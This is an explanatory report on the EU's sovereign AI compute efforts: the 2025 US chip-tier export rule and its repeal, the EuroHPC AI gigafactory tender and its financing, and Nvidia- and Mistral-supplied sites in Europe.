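# The European Union's sovereign AI compute programme and its objections to US chip tiers

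## The US chip tiers of January 2025 and Europe's objections

The European Union's sovereign AI compute programme is a group of public and private projects that aim to give Europe more of its own compute, the computing capacity needed to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The programme took shape from February 2025, when the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. A month earlier, the United States had issued a rule that sorted countries into groups for the purchase of advanced AI chips and left 17 of the 27 EU member states outside the favoured group. The United States never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026. The rule still illustrates the dependence that worries European officials, because a US agency would have decided how much compute Poland or Portugal could host.

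### How a US export licence binds a European buyer

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations AI models need, mostly multiplications of very large tables of numbers. The Californian company Nvidia designs the most widely used ones, including the H100, to which other chips are often compared. Nvidia has no chip factories, so the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H100 to its designs. A data centre operator in Warsaw who orders H100s may therefore receive chips that have never been in the United States.

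US export law can cover chips made abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls goods that leave the United States and, under the foreign direct product rule, goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment. Where BIS requires a licence, the seller must get one before shipping the goods, and a buyer must get one before passing them on.

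In June 2026 BIS fined the German company Bosch about $36 million over sensors and software that two of its subsidiaries had produced in Germany and whose end users were the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), US law covered these products because the German plants relied on equipment and microcontrollers derived from US technology.

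BIS measures AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The strictest US chip controls begin at a TPP of 4,800.

### The exempt list, the caps and the approved companies

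The Biden administration released the AI diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) by default required a licence for every export of an advanced AI chip to any country. BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule to cover these chips whatever their destination. The rest of the rule set out exceptions to the licence requirement.

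The broadest exemption let companies from the United States and 18 other listed countries buy chips without a licence. Ten of the 18 are EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The list omitted the other 17 EU members: Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. BIS did not call these groups "tiers", but lawyers soon did. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* places the listed countries in Tier 1, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo (including China and Russia) in Tier 3, and all other countries in Tier 2.

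To qualify for the exemption, a buyer had to be located in a listed country, and both it and its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in listed countries. It also had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips on to companies based outside the listed countries without permission from BIS.

For Tier 2 buyers, BIS provided three routes:

- **Small orders.** A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, provided that the exporter sold to it directly and notified BIS. A White House fact sheet described the limit as applying per order, but the text of the rule sets it per buyer and calendar year.
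- **Licences under a country cap.** Above that amount a buyer needed a licence. BIS would normally grant licences until the chips licensed to a country reached 790 million TPP for the whole of 2025 to 2027, and would then refuse them. The White House put this at 50,000 advanced chips per country. A government that gave Washington satisfactory security assurances could have its cap doubled.
- **Validated end users.** A data centre company could apply for approval in advance and then receive chips without a licence for each order. Those chips did not count against the country cap.

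Validated status came in two forms. Companies headquartered in the exempt countries could apply for universal status, a single approval that let them build almost anywhere. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in the exempt countries and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside them. US companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. National status was open to companies from nearly everywhere, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It limited each company's compute in each country, and the limit rose every quarter, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS set these limits to keep an approved company about twelve months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models.

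### A 100,000-chip site in Poland

Suppose that a Polish company had planned a site with 100,000 H100s, about the scale the EU later chose for its AI gigafactories. At 15,800 TPP per chip, the site comes to:

100,000 × 15,800 = 1,580,000,000 TPP

That is twice the cap for the whole of Poland over three years. The company could have bought at most half its chips under ordinary licences, and only if no other licensed buyer in Poland had used any of the allowance.

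| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Does the site fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Country cap, 2025–27 | 790 million for all of Poland | 50,000 | No |
| Doubled country cap | 1,580 million for all of Poland | 100,000 | Only if nobody else draws on the cap |
| National validated end user, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million per company | 100,000 | Yes |
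| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064 million per company | 320,000 | Yes, three times over |

The doubled cap would have been an unreliable basis for the project because it depended on a deal between Warsaw and Washington. The codified text in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) shows that the list of countries with such a deal was still empty in July 2025.

With national validated status, a Polish company could have installed 40,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2025 and reached 100,000 by the fourth, without using any of Poland's national cap. The rule therefore allowed a site of this size in Poland, but only if the company applied to BIS, passed a review by several US agencies, and met security standards that included FedRAMP High, which the US government uses for its own sensitive cloud services. BIS also required supply chain, personnel and ownership checks.

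A French company building the same site outside Paris would have needed no licence and faced no cap. It would have had less of an advantage in Poland, where universal status allowed it to place only 7% of its compute. To install 100,000 H100s there, it would have had to own about 1.43 million. No European company had a fleet that size, which is on the scale of the largest American cloud companies. In practice the French company would probably have applied for national status, on the same terms as a Polish one. The Polish company could not have avoided the restrictions by building in France, because the exemption also depended on where a company had its headquarters.

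Under the 7% limit, the companies best placed to build very large sites quickly in the 17 states were the American hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A rule that limited Poland's purchases of American chips would therefore also have tended to increase its reliance on American cloud services.

### What Europe objected to, and what Washington wanted

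The Commission responded on the day of the release. In their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the commissioners responsible for technology and trade argued that it was in America's own economic interest for the EU to buy advanced chips "without limitations", and that Europe was not a security risk because the EU and the United States already cooperated closely. They said they had raised their concerns with the outgoing administration and would do the same with the next one.

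Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania objected on different grounds. In a joint statement published by the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they warned that the list risked "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market" and would hold back their national AI industries.

The US government gave several reasons for the tiers, not all of them about risk. BIS wanted to prevent diversion. It pointed to Chinese companies that had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips, and argued that some risk of theft or diversion existed even in allied countries with strong export controls. The White House also wanted to maintain US leadership, with the world's AI running "on American rails" and the most advanced models trained in the United States. BIS meant the caps to work as an incentive too, since a company that wanted more chips would have to adopt US security standards. Harithas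 (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the result as an attempt to balance "multiple, often competing variables in a single formula".

The Commission's argument that Europe was not a security risk was fair but incomplete. BIS named two criteria for the exempt list. A government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. BIS published no findings on individual countries, so it is impossible to tell which criterion Poland or Austria failed. There was some basis for judging member states separately on the first criterion, because national authorities issue the licences and enforce the rules, even though all 27 share the same EU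 law on dual-use exports. The second criterion has little to do with whether a country can be trusted. A small, reliable ally with few AI companies might well fail it, and the Commission's argument would not have helped such a country.

The US and Europe partly agreed on the economic argument. BIS itself wrote that the world would not get the full benefit of AI unless trusted foreign buyers could obtain chips in large quantities, but the two sides disagreed over the conditions. The rules would have had little effect on most buyers in the 17 states, since few needed more than 1,700 H100s a year. A cap of 50,000 chips would probably not have limited a country the size of Latvia before 2027. The rules burdened the largest projects, and investors choosing between a site in Germany that needed no permission and one across the border that did.

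The Baltic objection seems the hardest to answer. The certificate that exempt buyers signed would have restricted dealings between European companies. A Dutch company would have needed authorisation from BIS to resell its used H100s to a Lithuanian one. A French cloud provider would have needed it to rent an Estonian developer enough compute to train a closed AI model above 10²⁶ operations, the rule's threshold for the most advanced systems. Smaller rentals and ordinary access to finished models would have been unaffected. Goods cross the EU's internal borders without customs checks, which could explain why Washington needed such promises, but is also a reason to assess the EU as one territory instead of splitting it in two, as the list did.

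### Withdrawal, a stricter draft and repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and harmful to American innovation. In the announcement, BIS also made a complaint close to Europe's own, that the rule damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" (quoted by Kharon, a risk analytics company).

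The rule already faced a strong campaign in the United States when Europe protested against it, so it would be wrong to credit Brussels with the change. American companies had opposed the rule from the start, and in April seven Republican senators urged its withdrawal, arguing that it would push buyers towards cheap Chinese substitutes.

BIS told its staff not to enforce the diffusion rule, but the announcement did not repeal it, and the text remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect. For eighteen months, the 17 states' free access to chips depended on an enforcement policy that officials could have reversed without writing a new rule.

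During that time the Commerce Department came close to something stricter. In early March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) revealed draft regulations under which companies would need US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, to any country. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* gives the thresholds, in units of Nvidia's GB300, a much faster successor to the H100:

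- Up to 1,000 chips, exporters would go through a simplified review and might qualify for an exemption.
- Above that, buyers would need clearance before anyone could apply for a licence, and might have to disclose their business activities and admit US inspectors.
- At 200,000 chips under one company in one country, the host government would have to negotiate with Washington, give security assurances and commit to investment in American AI infrastructure.

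Unlike the 2025 diffusion rule, this draft had no list of favoured countries, so France and Germany would have lost their exemption. Its investment condition also had no obvious connection with the diversion of chips to China. The draft treated access to chips as something to trade, which fits Axios' report in *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* that the president regarded chip exports as leverage in talks with other countries. But a White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's position, and an industry source called it "diffusion 2.0".

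The US government withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official described the discussions as preliminary, although the Commerce Department had already sent the draft's sixth version to other agencies for review on 26 February. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the draft was part of the same rulemaking that BIS had planned to use to rescind parts of the diffusion rule, so the withdrawal delayed the formal repeal again.

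No new set of tiers followed. In July 2026 BIS made an arrangement for one country, the United Arab Emirates, and named the organisations there that could receive advanced chips without a licence. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) lists these organisations. The Emirati company G42's permission expires in April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise.

BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in a rule mainly about Chinese companies' remote access to chips. The deletions include the exempt list, the country caps, the small-order exemption and the validated-end-user scheme for data centres (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). The November rule also added licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but for no EU state. BIS kept one part of the 2025 text that matters in Europe, the foreign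 direct product rule for advanced chips, which still applies worldwide (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An H100 that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a buyer in Warsaw or Paris therefore remains subject to US export law, although in December 2026 neither buyer would ordinarily need a licence for it.

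## How the EU funds and selects AI gigafactories

### InvestAI and the 77 proposals

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a €200 billion plan, at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, four weeks after the US tiers came out. A group of companies and investors called the EU AI Champions Initiative had pledged €150 billion over five years, and the Commission wanted to add €50 billion. The plan included a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, very large computing sites that companies would build and run with public support.

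Very little of this was new public money. The €150 billion consisted of private investment plans, which the Commission could not enforce. The Commission planned to fund its own share initially from existing EU programmes, such as Horizon Europe for research and Digital Europe for technology, and invited member states to contribute from their regional development funds.

The EU already had a smaller scheme, called AI factories. An AI factory is a service centre attached to a publicly funded supercomputer, where researchers and small companies get computing time and technical help. The EU body that buys and runs these supercomputers is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). By mid-2026 it had 19 AI factories in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion, according to its *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026). The most powerful uses JUPITER, a German machine that performs like about 24,000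 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

In 2025 EuroHPC JU asked companies for informal gigafactory proposals. In draft slides, it offered public grants of up to 35% of the cost of the computing equipment, with industry paying the rest and all the running costs. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports 77 proposals and names ten countries with potential sites. Four of the ten (Poland, Czechia, Greece and Portugal) were outside the exempt group in the US rule. Von der Leyen called the response "overwhelming", but the proposals did not commit anyone to spending money.

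### The 2026 regulation and the worries of ten states

EuroHPC JU had no legal power to support gigafactories until the Council of the European Union, where the member states' governments vote, adopted *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* on 16 January 2026. The regulation defines a gigafactory by its ability to handle very large AI models from development through to large-scale use. Only the preamble gives a size, which is at least three to four times the number of advanced processors in the most powerful AI factories. Using JUPITER as the reference, that means 72,000 to 96,000 H100-equivalents.

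Each consortium needs a coordinator, a company or public body that represents it and signs the contract. The coordinator must have its headquarters in the EU, and people or entities established in the EU must control it. EuroHPC JU later defined control to include veto rights, board appointments and financial or commercial ties, so an American company could not meet the test simply by limiting itself to a minority stake with special rights. A separate hosting entity operates the site. It must be established in a member state, but the regulation does not set the same test of control for it.

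The regulation lets the EU contribute up to 17% of a site's spending on computing equipment. One or more countries in EuroHPC JU must at least match the EU's contribution. The consortium covers everything else, including the building, electricity and staff.

All delegations voted in favour, but ten states recorded their concerns: Austria, Czechia, Denmark, France, Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden. In their statement, annexed to the Council of the European Union's *CM 1243/26* (2026), they complained that they had to make binding commitments "within a matter of weeks" without seeing drafts of the procurement agreement, the call or the hosting agreement. They also wanted time to add their own security specifications and preferred financing terms.

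These were practical objections from governments that supported the project, and the timetable soon justified them. EuroHPC JU had planned to open the call in February 2026 or later. It opened on 30 July, after 18 countries, by Verdict's count, had signed the joint procurement agreement.

### Paying for computing time

The call invites bids for up to seven gigafactories in two lots, with four medium sites in Lot 1 and three large ones in Lot 2. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), a medium site starts with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents and grows to at least 75,000, while a large one starts with 40,000 and grows to at least 100,000. The H100 is only a unit of measurement, since EuroHPC JU expects bidders to install the newest chips available.

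The regulation allowed public bodies either to help pay for the equipment at the start or to promise to buy computing time worth the same amount. EuroHPC JU originally intended to let each consortium choose, but the final tender offers only the purchase of computing time.

The consortium signs a contract, raises the money and has up to 18 months to get the site running. Public payments begin once the site passes a technical audit and continue for five years. If the site never opens, the public buyers owe nothing. EuroHPC JU will buy a finished service that includes software tools and ready-to-use AI models, because many public bodies and small companies could do little with chips alone.

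Suppose a large site spends €1.2 billion on equipment in its first phase, and the EU and the host country together promise it €400 million, or €80 million a year for five years. The consortium still has to raise the whole €1.2 billion, but it can show lenders a government contract that covers a third of that sum. Investors bear all the construction risk but only part of the risk that too few customers will come.

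This arrangement protects taxpayers better than a grant would, but it helps bidders less when they need cash, so it favours consortia with wealthy members. In its preliminary June slides, EuroHPC JU also planned to require an average turnover above €200 million and experience of building and operating an AI site of at least 5 megawatts (MW). A full medium gigafactory needs 120 MW, 24 times as much, so EuroHPC JU evidently did not expect many bidders to have built anything that large.

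Independent experts will assess each bid's technical quality, impact and finances. EuroHPC JU will then combine their scores with the number of chips, the level of service and the price per chip-hour. EuroHPC JU excluded member states from the evaluation so that nobody could attribute the choice of winners to a national government, which matters under EU state-aid law.

### A €10 billion budget with €1 billion of EU money secured

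The EU's contribution comes in two phases, and the participating states must at least match it in both.

| | Each medium site | Each large site | All seven sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, second phase (planned) | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| Matching money from states | €500 million | €1 billion | €5 billion |
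| **Total public money** | **€1 billion** | **€2 billion** | **€10 billion** |
| H100-equivalents, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| H100-equivalents, full size | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Power at full size | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |

Only the EU funding in the first row is secure, because it comes from the current seven-year EU budget, which ends in 2027. The €4 billion for the second phase depends on the 2028 to 2034 budget, which the member states have not yet agreed on. Member states match the EU's first-phase money, which brings secure public funding to about €2 billion, a fifth of the total.

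The €10 billion is best read as a ceiling. Even if the next budget provides the €4 billion, the 17% limit may prevent the sites from drawing all of it. To receive the full €1 billion from the EU, a large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment (€1 billion ÷ 0.17), but EuroHPC JU estimates that a whole gigafactory, buildings included, would cost at least €4–5 billion. A large site that spent €5 billion on equipment would get at most €850 million from the EU.

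Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the whole programme at €30 billion. This is consistent with the €10 billion of public money and more than €20 billion of private investment expected in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). In February 2025, the EU planned a €20 billion gigafactory fund. By July 2026, it hoped private investors would spend roughly that amount, and its own firm commitment was about €1 billion.

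If the second phase does not go ahead, the four medium sites among the seven gigafactories could each stop at 25,000 H100-equivalents. That is hardly more than the JUPITER AI factory has today, although the gigafactories were supposed to be three times its size.

### How the sites compare with American ones

At full size, the seven sites would together have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, about 25 times JUPITER's capacity. This would greatly increase the compute available to European researchers and start-ups.

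The EU programme is modest by American standards, using power as a rough measure. *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes* (Sean, 2026) describes a single 6,000 MW site that SpaceX plans in Arizona. The seven EU sites together would need at least 930 MW, about 15% of that. SpaceX has not yet built the Arizona site, which in November still needed a county permit and a power contract.

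The European sites will probably hold more computing capacity than EuroHPC JU's minimums require. At full size, those minimums are equivalent to 1.5 to 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, but EuroHPC JU's guide figures for the first phase are equivalent to only 0.5 to 1.25 kilowatts, because newer chips do more work per unit of electricity. A 120 MW site with the latest chips could well hold twice the required 75,000 H100-equivalents. American sites will also gain from newer chips, so the ratio of European to American capacity would stay about the same.

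The timetable widens the gap. EuroHPC JU plans to choose the winners from early 2027, so the first phase may not start running until the second half of 2028. The expansion can take up to another year once the money is available, so 2029 is a realistic date for the first full-size site. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) shows that 20 of the 96 very large AI sites that the research group Epoch AI tracks worldwide were already under construction in November 2026.

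### The sovereignty conditions and the exception for hyperscalers

EuroHPC JU defines sovereignty for this tender as the EU's ability to "master key technologies" and keep autonomous control over the gigafactory. Some of the resulting conditions decide whether a bid is eligible at all: the site must be in the EU, the coordinator must be under EU control, and the plan must reach the minimum number of chips. Most of the others count towards the bid's score:

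- **Data.** The site's operational data, including logs and telemetry, must stay in the EU and under the jurisdiction of a member state.
- **Staff.** Qualified staff of the coordinator or the hosting entity must run the critical systems from within the EU.
- **Software.** A European-controlled set of cloud and AI software should be in use within four years of the site's opening.
- **Users.** The operator must screen everyone who uses the site. A body made up of the Commission and the countries that fund the site must approve any access by foreign entities that might raise security concerns. It must also approve a change of ownership.

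There is no comparable requirement for chips. EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to consider European processors in the second phase, if they judge the processors mature enough. Bidders may buy hardware from any supplier in Europe or "likeminded countries", according to the Commission's announcement, *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with three American chipmakers.

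According to the June slides, consortia that buy American processors would have to ensure compliance with any US restrictions on how the gigafactory uses them. Elsewhere, the tender requires infrastructure "immune from extraterritorial interferences", which is hard to reconcile with this condition. A site using Nvidia chips could meet that requirement for its data and staff, but hardly for the chips themselves.

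The most disputed exception concerns anchor customers, which commit early to renting a large part of a site. EuroHPC JU allows hyperscalers to take this role, so an American cloud company could rent capacity in a gigafactory, run its own services there and sell them to its own customers. Those services would be exempt from the data residency rule and the general sovereignty conditions, but not from the screening of users. The tender is open to companies from all OECD countries, so American companies can also join a consortium as members or subcontractors, but they cannot coordinate it.

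The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI entrepreneurs, had warned against this outcome in March. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), the Forum asked EuroHPC JU to exclude any consortium in which a non-European hyperscaler held a dominant or controlling position. It also asked for capacity to be reserved for European users, with prior approval required for every allocation to anyone else. Otherwise, it wrote, Europe would have "invested billions in reinforcing the very dependencies it set out to overcome".

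EuroHPC JU met part of the first request through the rule on coordinators. It largely did not meet the second, since foreign customers need approval only if they might raise concerns about EU interests or security. The letter also asked for flexible national financing, which the tender partly provides because states pay over five years and only after a site has opened.

### Who will use the capacity

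The European Commission's *AI Gigafactories* bases the case for building now on a "critical deficit" in large-scale computing that holds back European developers of advanced models. Investors hesitate to build capacity before there are customers for it, but developers cannot plan to use capacity until it is built. A public buyer that commits early can break this deadlock. EuroHPC JU defends the role of hyperscalers on similar grounds, arguing that they can use a site's capacity in its first years while European demand grows.

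Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, argued in a 2025 policy brief that the Commission treated a lack of compute as the main reason for Europe's weakness in AI, when demand would decide whether the billions paid off. Open Future, a European think tank, argues in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the customers big enough to make gigafactories viable will probably include the same companies whose dominance the programme is meant to reduce. It adds that very large sites also steer European AI towards the kind of work that needs them.

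The two sides agree that European demand may be too small at first, but disagree about whether it will grow enough to use the sites' full capacity. This matters because public purchases equal at most 34% of the equipment's cost, so the consortium must earn most of its income from other customers. Bidders can use letters of intent and advance contracts as evidence of demand, but these need not come from European companies.

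EuroHPC JU requires a diversification plan from each bidder, but this only partly addresses Open Future's first point. The plan commits a site to seek more European customers over time. However, the first phase is the smallest, and a hyperscaler that signs a long contract at the start could occupy much of it for years.

Expensive electricity would hurt a gigafactory's margins far less than weak demand would. A 150 MW site at full load uses about 1.3 million megawatt-hours a year, so paying €50 more per megawatt-hour than an American competitor would add about €66 million to its annual costs. An investment of €4–5 billion, spread over five years, costs €800 million to €1 billion a year, even if the machines sit idle.

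### Two deadlines and few known bidders

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October EuroHPC JU moved the deadline to 3 December, after it had received no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids by then is only weak evidence of low interest, since bidders for large contracts often submit in the final days.

On 5 November EuroHPC JU set separate bidding deadlines for large and medium sites. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) keeps the 3 December deadline for large sites but gives bidders for medium sites until 4 February 2027, so that all member states can complete their budget procedures and commit their money. The ten states had raised much the same problem in January. According to Agence Europe, the countries taking part in the medium lot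 include Czechia, Denmark, Finland and France.

Few bidders have made their plans public. On 16 November, the network equipment maker Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Verda and Nscale, and the energy storage company Skeleton announced a joint Nordic-Baltic bid (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Nscale is British, so it can take part but cannot be the coordinator. The German cloud company Polarise (2026) said in August that it planned to bid as part of a consortium. Romania has formed a Black Sea consortium, although Lockwood found no clear industrial leader in it.

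By 5 December, two days after the deadline for the large sites, EuroHPC JU had not announced how many bids it had received.

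## What Nvidia and Mistral supply in European sovereign AI projects

### The Paris announcements of June 2025

The EU's gigafactories will probably not start running before the second half of 2028. Private companies already have several new AI sites in Europe that they call sovereign, meaning roughly that a European company runs them under European law. Nvidia supplies the chips for the best-known ones.

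Much of this building goes back to a European programme that Nvidia presented at its Paris conference on 11 June 2025, four weeks after Washington announced the end of the chip tiers. Nvidia (2025) promised more than 3,000 exaflops on its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The partners included cloud companies and telecoms operators such as Orange and Telefónica. Nvidia gave large chip numbers for only three countries: 18,000 "Grace Blackwell systems" for Mistral in France, 14,000 chips for two cloud companies in the UK, and 10,000 for an industrial cloud in Germany.

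An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. Nvidia did not specify the bit length of the operations in its 3,000-exaflop figure, and the number of chips needed to reach that figure depends heavily on it. If Nvidia meant 4-bit operations, 3,000 exaflops would take about 150,000 Blackwell chips, several times the 42,000 it itemised. Chip counts and megawatts are more reliable measures of the projects' size.

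Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023 to develop AI models, announced its part on the same day. Mistral AI's *Mistral Compute* (2025) describes a cloud service that offers anything from bare servers to finished AI products, running on "tens of thousands of GPUs" (graphics processing units, the AI chips Nvidia makes). The figure of 18,000 comes from Nvidia. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* places the GPUs in Essonne, south of Paris.

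Nvidia's figure of 18,000 Grace Blackwell "systems" could mean 18,000 or 36,000 AI chips, because each Grace Blackwell module contains two. The lower number is more likely, since 36,000 chips would draw about 65 MW, including their share of the rack's power, and Mistral's site in Essonne has 44 MW. Each chip performs about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so 18,000 would equal roughly 45,000 H100s, nearly twice the capacity of JUPITER, the EU's most powerful AI factory.

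### What is running and what is only planned

Mistral received its first machines in July 2025, began running its own services on them in February 2026 and opened them to outside customers in March, according to Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*. In June 2026 Nvidia reported that all 18,000 systems were operating.

In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million (€722 million) to buy a second batch of 13,800 GB300s, a later Blackwell model, for its site at Bruyères-le-Châtel in Essonne. Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*, reports that the chips would bring the site to 44 MW. The two batches together would need about 57 MW, so either some of the first 18,000 chips are elsewhere or the two counts overlap. Nvidia still described the Bruyères data centre as under construction in June, so 18,000 is the safer figure for the number of chips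 Mistral then had in operation.

| Project | Planned size | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, first deployment | 18,000 GB200 systems | Operating in June 2026 |
| Mistral, Bruyères-le-Châtel | 44 MW, including 13,800 GB300s | Under construction in June 2026 |
| Mistral, Paris South campus | 10 MW | Announced in June 2026 |
| Mistral, Sweden | €1.2 billion investment | In preparation in February 2026 |
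| Mistral, capacity partly for Microsoft | Thousands of Vera Rubin chips | Announced in July 2026 |
| Campus AI, near Paris | 1,400 MW | Due to open by 2028 |
| Deutsche Telekom, Munich | 10,000 Blackwell chips | Opened in February 2026 |

Campus AI is a joint project of Mistral, Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. Mistral's own targets are 200 MW by 2027 and up to 1,000 MW by 2030. The 2030 target is slightly more than all seven EU gigafactories would use at full size. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in August, in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, that "almost none of it exists yet". The 18,000 chips that were running in June account for about 3% of the 2030 target.

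At the March purchase price of about €52,000 per chip, the computing equipment alone for 1,000 MW would cost roughly €29 billion. Mistral had raised about €6 billion from investors by September 2026, according to Oman Observer's *French AI Mistral raises $3.5 bn amidst strategy shift*. Its finance chief expected annual recurring revenue to reach $1 billion by the end of the year (Channel Insider's *Mistral Hits $24B Valuation as Europe Backs Sovereign AI*).

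### Deutsche Telekom's industrial cloud in Munich

The German project is smaller and took less time to build. Deutsche Telekom and its IT subsidiary T-Systems opened the Industrial AI Cloud in early February 2026, after six months of work with Nvidia and the data centre company Polarise (T-Systems' *Germany's first AI factory for industry goes into operation* (2026)). It is aimed at manufacturers, research institutes and public bodies. *Quantum leap in German AI* (2026) estimates that it raised the country's AI computing capacity by about half. The increase is this large mainly because Germany had little capacity before.

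eMove360's *Industrial AI Cloud by Deutsche Telekom and NVIDIA* (2026) puts the investment at around €1 billion, all of it private, and reports that workers were still installing chips when the site opened. Converge Digest reports that customers were already using more than a third of the capacity. That is a respectable start for a new site, but it is too early to tell whether European demand will fill much larger ones.

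Munich's 10,000 chips include some from Nvidia's RTX PRO line, which are less powerful than the 18,000 chips in Mistral's first deployment, so Munich has well under 56% of that deployment's capacity.

German companies run most of the rest, with Polarise as the data centre partner and Telekom and the software company SAP providing the cloud services and business applications (RCR Wireless' *Deutsche Telekom launches industrial AI factory in Munich*). Nvidia supplies the chips, and it says the platform also includes its AI Enterprise software and Omniverse, its system for simulating factories and machines. A carmaker that builds a virtual copy of its assembly line in Omniverse would have to redo much of that work to leave Nvidia, even if Telekom found another chip supplier.

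### Who supplies each layer of Mistral Compute

Mistral describes its service as a European alternative to American and Chinese cloud providers. The table shows who supplies each part of the service and how hard it would be for Mistral to replace each supplier.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Based in | Difficulty of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and power | Eclairion, EcoDataCenter, Digital Realty | France, Sweden, US | Moderate: other owners exist, but new sites are slow to build |
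| Chips | Nvidia, with TSMC as manufacturer | US, Taiwan | Very high |
| Networking | Nvidia inside each rack | US | High inside racks, lower between them |
| Chip software | Nvidia | US | High |
| Cloud operation | Mistral | France | Mistral does this itself |
| Models | Mistral, Z.ai | France, China | Low |
| Customers | Microsoft, ASML, other European companies | US, Europe | High for Microsoft, moderate for the rest |
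| Capital | ASML, Samsung, US funds, mostly French banks | Europe, South Korea, US | Moderate |

**Sites.** Eclairion, a French company that specialises in high-density data centres, built the data centre at Bruyères. The site for the 10 MW cluster on the Paris South campus is a building owned by the American company Digital Realty (Režić (2026), *Mistral AI širi AI infrastrukturu s Digital Realty*). An American landlord matters less than an American chip supplier, because Mistral could move the machines to another building, at some cost.

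Every AI chip that Mistral lists for the service comes from Nvidia. In the GB200 and GB300 racks, Nvidia's own links join 72 chips so that they work almost as one machine, and buyers cannot get the chips in this form without those links. Mistral has more choice of equipment for connecting the racks to each other, since several companies make suitable network switches.

The nearest substitute for an Nvidia chip is usually one from AMD, which is also American. The French cloud company Scaleway has chosen AMD chips for a supercomputer in Sweden, according to Telecompaper's *Scaleway plans GPU Zone in Denmark and supercomputer in Sweden*. That choice protects Scaleway against Nvidia's prices and shortages, but gives it little protection against US government restrictions.

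Some of the assembly is moving to Europe. Foxconn will build racks of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin systems in Czechia, and the French computer maker Bull will complete them in Angers. The chips will still be Nvidia's and subject to US export law.

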